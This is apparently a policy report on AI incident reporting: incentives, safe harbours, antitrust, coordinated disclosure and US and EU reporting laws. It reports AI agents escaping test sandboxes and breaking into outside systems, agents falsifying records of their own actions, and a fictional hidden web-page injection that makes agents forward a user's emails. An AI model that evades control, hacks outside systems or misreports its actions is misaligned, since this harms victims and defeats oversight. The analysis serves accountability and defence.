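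The act is also close to expiring. Its authority ended with the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities and other industries want one until 2035. A long renewal has support in both parties, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking it until it includes a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

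The uncertainty has produced some evidence of how much legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that private sharing "may collapse" without the act. When the act lapsed briefly in 2025, some organisations stopped sharing until the protections returned, according to Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs (quoted in Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share such information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

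Both accounts could be right. Companies that already share information have contracts and trusted colleagues, and they could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections. Most AI companies would be new to incident reporting, so a law that might expire every few months would probably do little to persuade them.

### Antitrust protection

Antitrust law adds to L when the information goes to a competitor. Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of an investigation may deter AI companies from working together on safety even when the benefit is clear. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, gave Congress the example of distillation, in which one developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He testified that Forum members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it (Just Security,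 *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*).

That article supports a bill, and its writers' organisation had advised the bill's sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would let companies exchange information about serious AI security risks. One of these is a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or contain an AI system, so an account of agents escaping a test might qualify. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the exchange if it seemed likely to increase the risks overall. A cautious company lawyer might therefore still want to approve each conversation.

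The bill would also create a much larger exemption, letting companies agree to delay or limit a model's release if they first notified the Justice Department. The Trump administration called AI companies' request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had earlier tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

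The exemption may be less necessary than its supporters think. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Antitrust law is also a weak excuse for not telling a victim or a government about an incident. If Congress wants companies to warn each other about incidents, it could pass the information-sharing part of the bill without the part about delays.

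### What the recipient can offer

A neutral recipient such as NASA can reduce both L and R. The federal government's plans for AI reporting are less neutral. Hoefer notes that the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. His department also buys AI systems, so a company might worry about losing a contract if it reported an incident. Even a neutral body would need a privilege like the hospitals', because without one a court could order it to hand over its files.

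Kolt and colleagues propose giving each recipient a different version of a report. Government officials would know which company had filed it. Other developers and independent experts would get a version without commercially sensitive details, such as how the company had trained the model, and possibly without the company's name. This would protect trade secrets better than reputations because, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, readers may still be able to work out who filed a report.

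Kolt and colleagues would also share this information only with developers that contribute some of their own. This raises b, and in the example the access would have to be worth more than $3 million to change the company's decision. But a company could earn access by reporting minor flaws while hiding the incident that would embarrass it. By contrast, the 2015 cyber law, as set out in the U.S. Code, gives federal agencies no authority to withhold threat information from a company that hasn't shared any. That is better for small companies, which may have little to contribute but still need warnings.

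Kolt and colleagues' most unusual suggestion is that developers pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. US coal-mining law similarly requires a mining company to post a bond before it digs, and the regulator releases the bond in stages as the company restores the land.

A hidden AI incident is harder to detect than unrestored mining land, where an inspector can see whether grass has grown back. A company that hid an incident would lose its deposit only if somebody found out. If the chance of discovery were 20%, the deposit would have to exceed $15 million to close the $3 million gap. The scheme would also need a definition of good faith. If filing a few reports a year were enough, the company could get its deposit back by sending trivial ones.

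A deposit may be more useful for getting several companies to commit to reporting together. Kolt and colleagues list developers' fear that competitors won't take part as one of the main obstacles, alongside trade secrets, reputation and liability. The first company to admit an incident looks worse than rivals that have stayed silent, as OpenAI did in July while Google's incidents were still unknown. If several companies had already paid deposits and agreed to report, R would be lower for each of them.

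### Making silence riskier

Outside detection affects d. Trajectory Labs, the testing firm whose agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website, published an unusually frank report on the same day that Epoch published its own account. Neely argues that the firm was candid because it could be certain that Epoch would publish. But both organisations also had reputations for openness to protect, so this is only one suggestive case.

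Tax law uses the same principle. US employers report wages to the tax authority, so an employee who leaves them off a tax return can expect the authority to notice. Cloud providers and testing contractors could play a similar role for AI if their contracts required them to notify the owner of any system an agent had entered. But contractors depend on AI companies for work, so they may be reluctant to report a client unless every contractor has the same duty.

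Raising the penalty P from $30 million to more than $45 million would also persuade the company in the example to report, but penalties have a drawback that detection doesn't. A company can hide only what it knows about, so a heavy penalty for hiding incidents gives it a reason not to search its logs. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar concern that a duty to disclose test results could discourage companies from testing rigorously. A penalty for hiding incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to keep and check records.

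**Whistleblowers** can raise d, the chance of discovery, without any outside monitoring. Suppose ten employees know about an incident and each has an independent 3% chance of telling somebody outside the company. The chance that at least one does so is about 26%. Combined with the existing 20% chance, that raises d to about 41%, which is enough to make the company report. But the company might respond by telling fewer employees about incidents, so fewer would learn from its mistakes.

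Speaking out can be expensive. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left. The company backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and other AI employees weren't illegal.

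Voluntary reporting has the same gap, because an employee who reveals a near miss may not be exposing a violation if no law requires the company to report it. Protection for AI employees would have to cover serious dangers as well as crimes, and it would need a clear definition of "serious" to be enforceable. Even then, an employee may struggle to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, weeks after objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it.

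**Insurers** can press companies to report because they want to know what they are insuring. Neely notes that insurers funded Lloyd's Register, which set ship standards long before governments did, and that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices. An AI insurer could offer discounts to companies that report incidents to a shared scheme, or refuse to pay for incidents a customer hid. Hoefer adds that insurers could learn from reports which safeguards reduce risk.

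Insurance could also discourage reporting. If premiums rise after every report, companies face another cost on top of L + R + c. Insurers may prefer to keep what they learn to themselves, since it helps them set better prices than their competitors. The largest AI companies, whose incidents other developers most want to hear about, may also be rich enough to do without insurance.

### Should a report excuse the incident?

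GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. The main argument for a safe harbour is that the government usually gives up little by offering it, because it can't punish incidents it never hears about. If the chance of discovering a hidden incident is only 20%, most will go unpunished anyway.

Critics object that companies don't deserve the same terms as pilots. Justin Philip Flores wrote in a comment on CircleID that, after the summer's escapes, it would be hard to persuade lawmakers or voters to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. The aviation waiver covers inadvertent violations, but a company that tests how well its agents can hack has chosen to take a risk, even if it never intended the agents to get out.

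Thallam (2026) strengthens the objection in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, arguing that the recent failures came from faulty testing environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for other rules on AI developers.

The critics are concerned about both fairness and incentives. To work out the incentives, suppose the company in the example could spend $0.6 million on a safer test environment that would reduce the chance of a break-in from 20% to 5%. The spending is worthwhile for the company if a break-in would cost it more than $4 million. That cost depends on whether hiding or reporting the break-in is cheaper.

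| Arrangement | Does the company report? | Cost of a break-in to the company | Expected saving from the safer test | Does it pay for the safer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No (7 against 10) | $6 million | $0.9 million | Yes |
| Chance of discovery rises to 40% | Yes (13 against 10) | $9 million | $1.35 million | Yes |
| Full immunity (L = 0) | Yes (7 against 4) | $3 million | $0.45 million | No |
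| Protection for the report only (L = 2) | Yes (7 against 6) | $5 million | $0.75 million | Yes |

In this example, full immunity persuades the company to report but also makes it careless. Better detection persuades it to report without making it careless, though somebody has to pay for the detection. Protecting only the report also works, because the company can still lose money over the break-in itself.

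The last row assumes that $4 million of the $6 million in legal exposure comes from what the report reveals and only $2 million from the break-in. If those amounts were swapped, L would be $4 million and the company would not report. A victim who learns of the break-in from the report may be able to prove most of the case from its own server records, so the protection could be worth much less than $4 million.

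Air accident investigations show how the law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. US law prevents people who sue over a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can still sue the airline or manufacturer and prove their case with other evidence. An AI incident reporting scheme could similarly prevent a company's report and its analysis of the cause from being used as evidence, while leaving the logs, contracts and alerts available to courts.

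Lawmakers could add conditions like those in the environmental policy. A company might keep the protection only if it told the victim promptly, preserved its logs and fixed the fault. It could lose the protection if it knowingly misled the scheme or ignored an earlier warning of the same problem. A company shouldn't lose its protection over an honest mistake in an early report, or its lawyers will want to wait to report until the investigation is over.

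In the Hugging Face attack, this protection would have covered OpenAI's account of how its staff had misunderstood the message board, so the company would have had less reason to leave it out of its first announcement. The protection would not have covered OpenAI's decision to resume the hacking tests on 7 July, and Hugging Face could have sued over that decision using OpenAI's internal records. The condition about earlier warnings would be harder to apply, because the people in charge hadn't understood the June alerts. If a misunderstood alert counted as an ignored warning, few companies could rely on the protection, since investigators can often find some missed sign after an incident.

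A pilot could test whether a safe harbour produces reports that companies would not otherwise make. Its staff could record how many of the reported incidents were already known to a victim, a contractor or a journalist. If nearly all were, the government would be giving up penalties in exchange for information it would have received anyway.

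## When should an incident be made public, and who should decide?

A company that has decided to report an incident still has to choose whom to tell and when. The people affected by the incident, the government, other developers and the public can each use the information differently.

If an AI agent breaks into a system, the developer should tell the system's owner first. The owner can start limiting the damage without knowing why the agent broke in, so the developer can phone within hours and explain later.

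A government needs to know about an incident if it may have to warn others, protect an essential service or deal with another country. According to GovCIO Media's *A Common Cyberattack Mistake Is Not Reporting Quickly Enough*, organisations often delay telling CISA about an attack because they are waiting for "the perfect time" or aren't sure how serious it is. Uncertainty is a poor reason to wait, since an agency that has seen similar cases may be better able to judge how serious the attack is.

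Other developers can usually wait a few days to learn what allowed the failure, unless they are running tests with the same faulty contractor or software.

People who can protect themselves from an incident, for example by disconnecting an agent from their email, should hear about it as soon as there is advice to give them. Everyone else mainly wants to know what happened and whether to trust the company, and can wait a few weeks for an accurate account.

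In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and foreign partners gave similar advice to technology and infrastructure companies about outages. ClearanceJobs reported that they recommended a factual summary tailored to each audience and free of "PR spin". Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told Security Magazine that the general principles weren't new and that the value was in the specifics and the timing. The same is probably true for AI incidents, where most people would agree that a victim should be told but may disagree about whether to do it immediately or after the investigation.

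### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Most people who look for flaws in software now practise some form of coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and the public after an agreed delay. Immediate publication would help attackers before users had a fix. But if nobody ever published, users wouldn't know about the risk and the maker could put off the repair, so the delay needs an end date.

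The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, normally publishes them after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, adopted a policy in 2021 that gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix.

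Project Zero's deadline drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Secrecy then protects users much less, because some attackers know about the flaw and most defenders don't.

Security teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information:

- **Red:** only the individuals who received it.
- **Amber+Strict:** people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
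- **Amber:** the same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know.
- **Green:** the recipient's wider community, but not the public.
- **Clear:** anyone.

The sender chooses the label, and recipients need permission to share the information more widely than it allows. After an AI incident, a developer could send the victim a Red message with account names, send other developers an Amber description of the failed safeguard and publish a Clear summary. The labels have no legal force of their own and no expiry date. A company could label an embarrassing report Amber and never change it, so an AI scheme should require a review date on anything not labelled Clear.

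### What the US guidance asks for

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is marked Clear. Its last three practices, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly", make up a stage called "Report". Listing these separately is useful because a company might otherwise assume that telling an agency could replace telling the victim.

To prepare for this stage, the agencies advise companies to rehearse reporting in their incident drills and to create a channel through which affected outsiders can contact them. The agencies add that some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. For now, each company has to judge whether an incident warrants all three kinds of notice.

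It is also unclear who should give the notice when several companies are involved. NIST lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. If a shop customises an agent and the agent breaks into a supplier's system, the shop and the model's developer could each assume the other will tell the supplier.

The agencies' guidance counts a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, but in announcing the guidance, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that read only the announcement might not report an agent that escaped its limits but stayed on the company's own network.

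### What victims need

A common complaint about the guidance is that it leaves victims exposed, as Parnes (2026) argued in December in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The guidance does cover affected parties, but it is voluntary and written for the organisations that run agents, so victims can't use it to demand anything.

The recommended inbound channel also helps only victims who know that an AI agent was involved and whose agent it was. Hugging Face knew that an agent was involved but not whose it was, so one shared address for reaching any developer would have helped. Services Australia knew neither, so it needed OpenAI to contact it.

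Contracts can require that contact in some cases. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommend that customers have their suppliers agree to report security incidents within a "risk-informed time frame". An AI developer could put such a clause in its contract with a testing firm. But an escaped agent may enter the systems of someone who has no contract with anyone involved.

When the developer contacts a victim, it should say whether it still has copies of anything the agent took. The victim should also be free to publish its own account. Hugging Face announced the July attack five days before OpenAI did. If Hugging Face had needed OpenAI's permission, other companies would have had less time to check their own systems.

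Epoch AI, the research group whose website Trajectory Labs' agents tried to break into, has proposed three minimum standards for firms that test AI models. Neely summarises them as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

**Consent** is straightforward if the tester knows which systems the agents will reach. No firm can ask permission from every website its agents might reach, so in practice the standard would limit agents to systems whose owners have agreed. The federal guidance similarly recommends restricting agents to an approved list of network addresses where possible.

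Monitoring is harder. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance warns against depending on AI monitors alone. To satisfy Epoch, monitoring would presumably need a person on duty throughout the test who could stop it.

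The owner of the affected system should receive a full report. Not all of it should be published, because complete logs may contain passwords, personal data or instructions for repeating the attack.

### Why AI strains the software rules

Coordinated disclosure usually assumes that the maker can fix the flaw, but with AI there may be nothing to patch. A model can respond harmfully to a prompt one day and harmlessly the next, and Microsoft points out that the root cause is a probability distribution, not a line of code. Its separate advice on responding to AI incidents warns that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect. Waiting for a complete fix could therefore delay publication forever. The deadline for publication should instead run from the date of the report, and developers should use that time to reduce the risk as much as they can.

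Models from several developers may share the same flaw. Longpre and Appel note that this makes it riskier to publish before all the affected developers have responded. A researcher who tells one developer and publishes after 90 days could expose the users of all the others.

Telling more companies about a flaw increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation told has an independent 2% chance of leaking the flaw before the publication date. The chance of a leak is then about 10% with five recipients, 45% with 30 and 87% with 100. Something similar happened with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors that Google's researchers reported to chipmakers in June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system. A coordinator that needs to tell 100 companies should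 have the public advice ready before it contacts them.

The third difficulty is that a description of an AI flaw may be all an attacker needs. Turning a software flaw into a working attack has traditionally taken some skill, but anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot. Delaying disclosure is also risky. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safeguard can allow thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one.

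But many AI incidents reveal nothing an attacker could use. Publishing the story of Anthropic's visa forms might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to commit a crime. A company that wants to keep an incident secret for security reasons should have to say what an attacker would learn from it.

### The Disclosure Coordination Center

Longpre and Appel's proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would pass a researcher's report on a shared flaw to everyone who could help fix it. A researcher would struggle to do this alone, because companies often build AI models into their products without telling the public, and no outsider has a complete list of who uses which model.

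The Center could also set a common publication date. Without one, the first developer to fix the flaw might announce it while others were still working on their repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has long coordinated the disclosure of flaws in software that many companies share.

A central office wouldn't get reports from researchers who feared being sued. Longpre and Appel say many researchers don't report the flaws they find, partly because companies' terms of service may forbid the methods needed to find them. They want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and to reward reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

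A hostile government would want to steal the Center's files, because they would list unfixed weaknesses in the world's most widely used AI systems. The Center could limit the damage from a theft by storing each working attack separately from the rest of the report and sending it only to companies that needed it for testing.

### Arguments for publishing

The most urgent reason to publish is to **warn people who can protect themselves**. In early December 2026, US agencies and a group of large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) advised readers to upgrade while he was still waiting for the situation to become clearer. A warning can be useful before its readers understand all the reasons for it, if it includes something they can do. This reason for publishing is weaker for incidents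 like OpenAI's agents getting into Hugging Face, which most people could have done nothing about.

Publication also lets **other developers learn**. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on a CircleID article, claims that Anthropic began searching its logs only after OpenAI's disclosure. If he is right, one public report led to the discovery of several other incidents. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, warns that if such lessons stayed inside a closed network, outsiders would keep making mistakes that its members already understood, and those mistakes could eventually harm the members too.

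**Accountability** depends on publication more than learning does, because voters and legislators can't respond to incidents they don't know about. Members of Congress demanded urgent action as more details of the Hugging Face attack emerged in August, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Publishing how thoroughly each company searches its records would help keep political attention from falling only on the companies that disclosed the most.

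The argument from trust is harder to assess. Once a newspaper had asked about the Gemini incidents, Google's silence probably looked worse than an early announcement would have. But regular reports of escaping agents may make people trust AI companies less. That isn't a good reason to withhold the reports, because if they are accurate, people's added caution may be justified.

### Arguments for holding back

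The strongest objection to making incidents public is that people could misuse the details. A working jailbreak or a map of an unpatched system shouldn't go on a public website. But a company can usually withhold the exact prompt and still say what kind of flaw it is, which systems have it and how users can protect themselves. If even a general description would let someone reconstruct the attack, the company should publish only the advice for users until the risk falls.

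**Privacy** is a reason to edit a report. An agent's logs may contain a customer's emails or the name of an employee who made a mistake, and readers seldom need either. Deciding whether to name the victim is harder. A small firm may reasonably want to stay anonymous, but if an agent copied its customers' records, the customers need to know which firm it was.

Companies also worry about premature findings. When Congress was considering a law on cyber incident reporting, Miller (2021), testifying for the technology industry, asked that companies have at least 72 hours to report and that reports cover only verified intrusions. Miller also asked Congress to require reports only from the affected organisation, not its vendors. These limits might reduce false alarms in ordinary cybersecurity, but they suit AI incidents badly because the organisation that an AI agent breaks into may not know about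 the intrusion, while the agent's developer has the logs.

The City of San José takes a better approach in its plan for AI incidents, which tells staff to share relevant facts quickly as they become available, follow up regularly and correct mistakes. A first notice could mark each statement as confirmed, suspected or unknown. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have done less harm if it had said that the company was still checking whether its agent had taken credentials.

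The last worry is that legal risk could **deter reporting**. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent security incidents. Both companies had disclosed incidents themselves. The FTC may have good reason to investigate, but other companies could conclude that it is safer not to disclose. They also can't predict the legal consequences of disclosure, because it is unclear how existing law applies when an AI agent hacks someone (*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson, 2026).

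Keeping the detailed report confidential would reduce this risk, and giving reporters something in return might too. After a national cyber exercise, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) concluded that organisations might report attacks sooner if the government shared information more widely and quickly. This conclusion was based on the exercise and participants' feedback, so it doesn't show how companies would behave in a real incident, but it does suggest that secrecy can also discourage reporting.

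### "Reports confidential, lessons public"

Under the draft SAFE scheme, SAFE might eventually publish some findings in addition to its members' own 30-day accounts, subject to safety considerations. Criticizing the draft in CircleID, Accascina asks whose safety this means, since without a clear answer a company could treat damage to its reputation as a danger to the public. As a compromise, Accascina proposes making "reports confidential, lessons public" the default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, reviewable and limited in time.

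The rule works well for the Gemini incidents. Other testers could have learned to check whether a fictional company shares its name with a real one, and to confirm that the test has no internet access, without knowing whose model was involved. Google could have allowed SAFE to publish that lesson in August and kept the rest confidential.

The rule works less well for the Medicare breach. A general warning about agents that get into government websites would have helped other developers, but Australians had a legitimate interest in knowing that the website was their government's and the agent was OpenAI's. The rule also gives the public little basis for judging a company's decisions, such as OpenAI's restarting its hacking tests in July. When an incident seriously affects outsiders, the public should get a short account that names the developer, even if the full report stays confidential.

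Publishing the lesson from an incident may be dangerous if it involves a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed, so somebody has to decide whether to withhold it. Accascina says the company should be able to correct errors and point out concrete risks but shouldn't be the sole judge. The other members of a reporting scheme aren't ideal judges either, since they may be the company's competitors or customers, and may want the same leniency when their own agents fail.

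Governments also have conflicts of interest. Hiscott and colleagues note that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI models but is not releasing the framework publicly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Lau and colleagues. One of the leaders of the task force that wants companies to report incidents therefore also heads an agency that is investigating two of those companies. In aviation, the FAA avoided a similar problem by asking NASA to receive the reports.

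A small independent panel would be better placed to decide. It could include a security specialist, someone experienced in representing victims and someone who had worked for an AI developer but had no current stake in one. The company would explain the risk, the victim could respond, and the panel would record the reasons for its decision. The panel should be able to reach a provisional decision within a day or two, because an attack may already be under way.

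An exception could last 90 days, like Project Zero's deadline, and the company would have to make its case again to renew it. Renewals should get harder to justify as more people learn about the flaw or developers reduce the risk. The panel could also publish a notice that it was withholding something, with the date of its next review. Project Zero began a trial of this approach in 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announced which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, but gave no technical details.

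### A decision procedure, with three cases

A company could work through these questions in order:

1. **Can anyone outside the company limit the harm?** If so, tell them the same day, even if much is uncertain.
2. **Does the incident affect a public body, an essential service, another country or many organisations?** If so, tell the relevant government by the next day. Any legal duty to report still applies.
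3. **Could the same failure happen elsewhere?** If so, tell other developers and deployers within days, through a coordinator if there are many of them.
4. **Would a public account help attackers?** If not, publish within 30 days. If so, publish the protective advice at once and ask the panel for permission to withhold the rest.
5. **When will somebody review what remains secret?** Set a date.

The deadlines are suggestions, and the three cases below are fictional.

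In the first, a library's AI agent tries to send an overdue notice to all 4,000 borrowers instead of the 40 who have overdue books. The mail server blocks the notice because of a limit on bulk email.

In the second, a researcher finds a short passage of text that can be hidden in a web page. When an agent reads the page, it forwards its user's emails to a stranger. The trick works on agents built on five developers' models. The developers reduce its success rate from 60% to 5% but can't stop it completely.

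In the third case, a developer tests an agent by asking it to compare bus fares. The agent gets into a foreign bus company's ticketing server and copies the names and addresses of 2,000 passengers. The developer finds the evidence in its logs five weeks later.

| Audience | Library near miss | Shared email flaw | Bus company intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those affected | Nobody outside the library | Businesses and users get advice at once: make agents ask before sending email | Phone call to the bus company the same day |
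| Government | No notice | Cybersecurity agency by the next day | Agencies in both countries by the next day |
| Other developers | Short report to the agent's supplier | All five on the same day, with one publication date | Details of the test within a few days |
| Public | One more in a monthly count, plus any new lesson | General description at 90 days, or within seven if attacks begin; exact text stays secret until a review | Account naming the developer within 30 days |

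The library's case needs little work, which matters if such events are common. Many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, according to Johnson's article on the federal guidance. Few people would read a thousand separate announcements, but a monthly count with a few well-chosen examples could show which safeguards were failing.

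Calling a partial repair of the email flaw a fix would be misleading. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The advice to make agents ask before sending email therefore matters more than the developers' improvement to their models. This advice can also be published immediately, because it was sensible before anyone found the flaw and doesn't reveal how the attack works.

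The developer should phone the bus company before finishing its investigation, though it may be tempted to wait, particularly after missing the intrusion for five weeks. The bus company can then check its server, warn the passengers and correct the developer's account before publication. If the bus company wants to publish first, the developer shouldn't be able to stop it.

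## Should reporting stay voluntary?

A developer could skip every step of that procedure, and in most cases no law would penalise the developer for it. Governments could keep reporting voluntary and try to make it more attractive. They could instead require companies to report almost every incident, including near misses. Or they could require companies to report serious events and leave the reporting of lesser ones voluntary.

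Few participants in the debate still defend a purely voluntary system. The Frontier Model Forum warns against broad mandates, but it asks for precise definitions rather than an end to legal duties. OpenAI opposed California's first AI safety bill in 2024 and has now asked the state to strengthen the law that followed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". The main disagreement is over which incidents companies should have to report.

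### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, which only the largest training runs do. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and a code of practice sets out the details for companies that sign it.

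The state entries below draw on the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and on two law firms' summaries, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to a model's weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows such a risk has grown | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if lives are in danger | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may pass reports to other agencies; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 |
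| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if lives are in danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The office may share reports with other agencies; anonymised totals from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | As in New York | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised totals from 2029 |
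| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone its report by keeping the investigation open. California's deadline runs from when the incident is discovered, a date that is easier to dispute.

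California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A company can supply these quickly and amend them later. But it doesn't have to include the cause, the fix or the number of runs, which other developers would need.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, as Merken and Scarcella note, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The hypothetical company in the earlier example would report only if staying silent carried an extra penalty of more than $15 million. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. Many companies will obey a reporting law whatever the fine,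 but a company that treats fines as a business expense could easily afford the state ones.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither quoted statement goes through the definition, but the text of the law explains most of the answer. An event has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

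1. **Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured.** Nobody was hurt.
2. **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** The law defines this kind of risk partly by what the model does, and the agents' conduct matched: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack came nowhere near that.
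3. **A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.** OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This requires no injury. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to produce it.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as another reason that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that. It covers only deception during a test meant to bring it out, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

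So only the fourth description was seriously in doubt. The best evidence on it came on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, when METR reported that the agents had falsified some records of their own actions. It is hard to say whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the law doesn't explain the phrase. The falsification was on a small scale, so Snow's answer may still be right, but California gave it before the public knew about the falsification.

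State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". According to AGORA's text of the law, the required yearly review covers only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition that excluded the attack isn't among them, so legislators would have to revisit it on their own initiative.

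New York and Illinois copied that definition almost word for word, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. From January, three states will therefore have a reporting duty that none of the summer's incidents would clearly have triggered. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that SB 53 is supposed to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. A duty that no incident triggers produces very little of that evidence, which undermines one of the law's main purposes.

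It is also hard to tell whether companies are obeying the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's first anonymised totals are due from January 2027. If the total is zero, readers won't know whether there were no reportable incidents or companies did not report them.

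### Did OpenAI have to report the attack in Europe?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but it may not have had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by a list of consequences, and Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably had none of them. It killed or injured nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and it is doubtful that it seriously harmed property or infringed anyone's fundamental rights.

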